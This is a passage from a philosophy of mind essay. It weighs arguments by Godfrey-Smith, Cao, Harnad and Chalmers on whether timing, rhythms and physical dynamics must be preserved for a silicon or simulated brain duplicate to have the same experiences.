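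Some of his evidence comes from the laboratory of Bruno van Swinderen, which studies fruit flies. In one experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Normally their brain activity matched the flicker of the large object, which flies tend to prefer. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit, so that the flies associated the small object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

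This is good evidence that the rhythm follows attention, but weaker evidence that experience depends on the rhythm, since both could result from some other process. The philosopher Ned Block put another problem to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and other devices constantly expose us to flicker that might disturb these rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much, it is surprising that the effects on experience are not more obvious. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

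Even if experience depends on rhythms, a time-scaled copy would keep them. Suppose a brain has a rhythm of 25 cycles per second that locks to a light flickering 5 times per second, so that each flicker takes five cycles. In a copy of the brain and the light that runs 100 times slower, a cycle takes 4 seconds and a flicker takes 20, still five cycles per flicker. Events that coincide in the original also coincide in the copy. Rhythms and synchrony therefore support including relative durations in functional organization. They would support including absolute durations only if a rhythm had to run at a particular number of cycles per second, which Godfrey-Smith does not claim.

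His view raises a problem for chips that reproduce only spikes. Such chips might remove the weak ion movements and with them the rhythm. If the rhythm affects when neurons fire, the chips would have to respond to it and help produce it to have the right input-output function. If it affects nothing, replacing the neurons could remove the rhythm without changing anything the subject thinks or does. Someone who says experience fades in that case faces Chalmers's fading qualia argument in full.

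### Is there such a thing as a perfect duplicate?

Godfrey-Smith also uses timing to attack the idea of a functional duplicate. He reasons that changing the timing of a process by even a millisecond changes what the brain does, though usually only slightly. A system made of other materials will differ from a brain in many such details, so it can be more or less similar to the brain but never a perfect functional duplicate. He concludes that small differences will accumulate as chips replace neurons, and that experience may change: "First a little, then a lot."

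Godfrey-Smith is right that Chalmers needs a tolerance, as we saw with clocked chips. But that doesn't mean the change in experience would be large. If the errors shift only the timing of words and movements by a few milliseconds, Godfrey-Smith would need to explain why such slight differences in functioning should go with a large difference in experience.

Block objects that this argument begs the question. The two sides disagree about whether experience can change while behavior stays the same, so a critic need not accept that it can't. Chalmers can reply that he assumes only that rational people are not massively mistaken about their own experience. A critic may reject that premise but must then accept that a subject like Joe is possible.

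When Godfrey-Smith presented these ideas in a talk, Chalmers raised his argument from noise, that a duplicate only has to do something the brain might have done. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons' own activity changes them, so the rules they follow are always changing too. Comparing the brain and its duplicate on a single operation misses how these effects build up over time.

This is a reason to test a duplicate over long periods, but it doesn't show that the duplicate must fail. A theorist can treat the strength of each synapse as a part-state and add rules for how it changes, as we did with the decaying level of our model neuron. Consistent errors, like those of the chip that always fires late, are the main danger because they would change what the duplicate learns.

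Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith continued the argument in an exchange about simulated worlds. In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagined a perfect simulation of every neuron and every other process that affects how the brain works, and said it would behave exactly as he does. Godfrey-Smith asked whether an extra millisecond here or there counts as a difference. Chalmers answered that the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we may be living in a simulation, requires only humanlike simulated people, not perfect copies of real ones.

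In *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith replied that this misses his point. He was criticizing the use of perfect simulations to argue that a simulated mind could be conscious at all. I think he is right, because the argument for organizational invariance needs isomorphs, and a merely humanlike simulation isn't an isomorph of anyone. Chalmers can still rely on approximate isomorphs, but then he needs the extended principle. Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that simulations could produce roughly humanlike experience at 10 percent.

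His argument about duplicates suggests that two systems can match more or less closely on any of the four readings, and it does not support one reading over the others. He counts both the total time a process takes and the simultaneity of parallel processes as functionally relevant. The total time sounds like an absolute duration, but he does not say that it would matter if a brain and its surroundings slowed down together.

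### How much detail a neuron's role contains

Godfrey-Smith credits many of these ideas to Rosa Cao, whose reasoning Seth summarizes as follows. Mental functions evolved together with the body's chemistry and came to depend on it in many ways, some of them arbitrary. A replacement has to satisfy all these dependencies, and few materials other than living tissue are likely to do so.

One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signaling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. Most signals arrive at a neuron's synapses, but nitric oxide can reach any part of the cell. A silicon replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places.

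The same example shows how timing enters into a neuron's role. The typical time a molecule takes to diffuse over a distance grows with the square of the distance, whereas a spike's travel time along a given type of fiber grows in proportion to the distance. If engineers stretched a brain to twice its length, spikes would take about twice as long to arrive and nitric oxide about four times as long. A molecule that had arrived just before a spike might then arrive after it. If the engineers instead slowed both signals by the same factor, the order would stay the same.

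Cao's argument therefore supports the view that relative durations matter, at a level of detail finer than spikes. It may show that silicon isomorphs are impossible to build, but it does not count against the principle, which only says what would be true if they existed.

### Simulated dynamics

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, raises an objection that would apply even to a simulation with perfect timing. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replies to Chalmers's account of computation with an argument that we can state in four steps:

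1. A simulation mirrors a process formally, meaning that we can interpret its symbols as standing for the parts of the process.
2. Formal mirroring does not give the simulation the physical properties of the process. Nothing moves in a simulated solar system, and a simulated heart pumps no blood.
3. Feeling may be a physical, dynamical property, like moving or pumping.
4. A simulation with the right causal structure may therefore feel nothing.

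Harnad calls this position dynamism. He distinguishes it from neuralism, the hypothesis that a mind needs specific properties of the brain, such as its biochemistry. Dynamism requires only that a mind have some dynamical properties, so it allows minds made of other materials.

Chalmers accepts that flying and digestion are not organizational invariants, so the dispute is about the third premise. Harnad explains why it is hard to test. We can see that a simulated planet isn't moving, but only the subject could observe whether a simulated brain feels anything. That difficulty makes it reasonable to take the premise seriously as a possibility, but it is not evidence that feeling is like moving.

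Harnad uses the same point against dancing qualia. Chalmers stipulates that the system functions in the same way before and after the switch is flipped. Harnad argues that this stipulation guarantees the system will report no change, so the lack of a report is no evidence that its experience stayed the same. On his view, even a system that lost all feeling would go on claiming to feel, because its functioning would be unchanged.

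Harnad's objection works best if the switch removes experience. While experience is missing, nobody is there to notice, and when it returns, the system's memories are the same as if it had never stopped. Chalmers needs the fading qualia argument for this case, because its subject, Joe, is conscious throughout and wrong about what he feels. Harnad's objection is weaker when red changes to blue, since a conscious subject is looking at the apple the whole time. He replies that noticing feels like something and need not be functional. But a subject who notices a change and can neither think about it nor act on it is much like Searle's patient, who knows he is going blind while his voice reports a red object.

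Although Harnad emphasizes dynamics, his examples tolerate changes of speed. A planet really moves whether its orbit takes one year or ten, and a heart that beats 40 times per minute still pumps blood. His argument distinguishes processes that really happen from symbols that represent them. A slow network of chips that send one another real signals might satisfy him, but a single processor working through a list of numbers at full speed would not.

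Harnad's argument therefore does not depend on which reading of "same organization" we adopt, because it adds a condition that all four readings omit. He does suggest that feeling might depend on conforming to the right differential equations. That would require at least the right relative durations, but it would require particular absolute durations only if the equations' constants must have particular values in seconds.

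*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) explains that integrated information theory also rejects the principle, because it holds that consciousness depends on what a system physically is, not on what it does.

### Is there a case for absolute durations?

How many seconds a process takes clearly matters to a brain that has to keep up with a body and surroundings running at normal speed. Harnad thinks the brain mostly guides the senses and muscles, and he doubts that we could separate a computational core from the parts that interact with the world. If he is right, slowing only the brain would disrupt nearly everything in it.

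But only speed relative to the body and surroundings matters here, as with Dennett's slow creature and its predators, and the reading of functional organization that includes relative durations already covers that. The same applies to the metabolism that Seth emphasizes, because a neuron only has to repair itself as quickly as it wears out.

If we set aside this coupling, the remaining evidence that real durations matter is weak. Researchers have linked experience to rhythms in particular frequency ranges, but these ranges differ. The fly experiments concern rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second, while Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that human visual awareness depends on faster rhythms in the gamma range. A frequency shared across species might suggest that cycles per second matter in themselves, but the species might share it because their neurons have similar ion channels or because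 they live in similar surroundings.

Electromagnetic field theories, which Seth mentions briefly, are a more interesting candidate. They identify the physical basis of consciousness with the fields that brain activity produces. Suppose a copy's cells go through the same voltages as a brain's, but 100 times more slowly, and their membranes store the same charge at each voltage. The currents that charge the membranes are then 100 times weaker, and so are the fields they produce in the surrounding fluid. Someone who thinks experience depends on the strength of these fields could say that the slow copy has fainter experience, or none.

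In this way, speed could matter even without a mismatch between the copy and its surroundings, but only because it changes the strength of the fields. Engineers could restore that strength by increasing the electrical resistance of the fluid, without changing any durations. We would also need evidence that field strength affects experience directly, and not just by changing how neurons fire.

Godfrey-Smith also says that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer in the duplicate, the experience differs too. This is plausible if he means only that the experience lasts longer, and a defender of the principle can accept it. A slowed headache may last for days by the clock and still be the same kind of headache. The theories of felt duration considered earlier suggest that it would not feel longer.

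None of these arguments gives us a good reason to think that experience depends on absolute durations themselves. They don't prove that it doesn't, either, because our evidence comes only from creatures that have similar chemistry and live in the same world.

### Functionalism with durations added

A functionalist who disagrees with this assessment could add durations to the definition of functional organization, specifying how long each transition takes as well as which states cause which. The result would still be a form of functionalism, because the definition would not mention what the components are made of.

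A melody consists of relations between notes, so musicians can play it on any instrument and at any tempo. A composer who adds a metronome marking fixes the tempo but not the instrument. Similarly, including absolute durations in a functional organization fixes the speed at which it runs but not the material that implements it.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's idea of medium independence helps make this more precise. A process is medium independent if its rules depend only on differences among the states of its parts, not on what kind of physical states they are. For example, a rule that switches a part on when two others are on could apply to voltages, water levels or raised hands. Digestion isn't medium independent, because it requires breaking down food.

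Durations fit between these two cases. The rule "fire if a second input arrives within 8.1 milliseconds" does not refer to neurons, silicon or any other material, so it seems to be medium independent in the sense that matters most to a functionalist. Yet it excludes any medium that can't respond quickly enough, such as people writing to each other by post. A requirement on relative durations is less restrictive, since a slow medium can meet it if all its parts are slow in the right proportions.

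Seth notes that Piccinini also allows for a functionalism without computation, in which the mind depends on functions that no Turing machine performs exactly. If continuous timing is one of these functions, a functionalist could hold that a digital simulation lacks experience while an analog machine with the same dynamics has it. This view still treats the right organization as enough for experience, but not the right program.

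The table shows how each version of the principle would treat a silicon copy with the right dependencies, assuming the copy is accurate enough and an outside clock measures the durations.

| What the organization includes | Copy at ordinary speed | Copy running 100 times slower | Copy that stops completely for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order plus shared steps | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Relative durations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
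| Absolute durations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

One advantage for Chalmers of adding absolute durations to functional organization is that systems that run faster or slower would no longer be isomorphs, so he could drop the exception he makes for them in the dancing qualia argument. The principle would claim less, but his argument would support a larger share of it.

If functional organization included real durations, the principle would not apply to slow systems. This would not imply that slow systems lack experience, but anyone who thinks they lack it would need to answer the argument from slowing everything together. A theorist who includes durations would also have to decide how much a duplicate's speed may differ from the original's, and it is hard to see what could justify an exact limit.

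Including durations in the definition of functional organization would also make isomorphs harder to build. Godfrey-Smith quotes Block's observation that some interactions between neurons, such as the slow spread of chemicals through the fluid around them, may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. An isomorph that only had to reproduce the steps in order could take as long as it needed over each one.

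Computing methods closer to the brain might be faster, but Seth argues that they could probably be implemented in fewer kinds of material. He describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to find useful configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some configurations depended on where components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. If brains exploit their materials in a similar way, a theorist could describe their organization without naming those materials, but very few other materials might be able to realize it.

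A larger computer would not necessarily solve the problem, because signals take time to cross it. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If every part of a simulated brain had to exchange signals with every other part in each millisecond of real time, the machine could not be wider than that, however many processors it had. If functional organization does not include absolute durations, the same machine could cover a continent.
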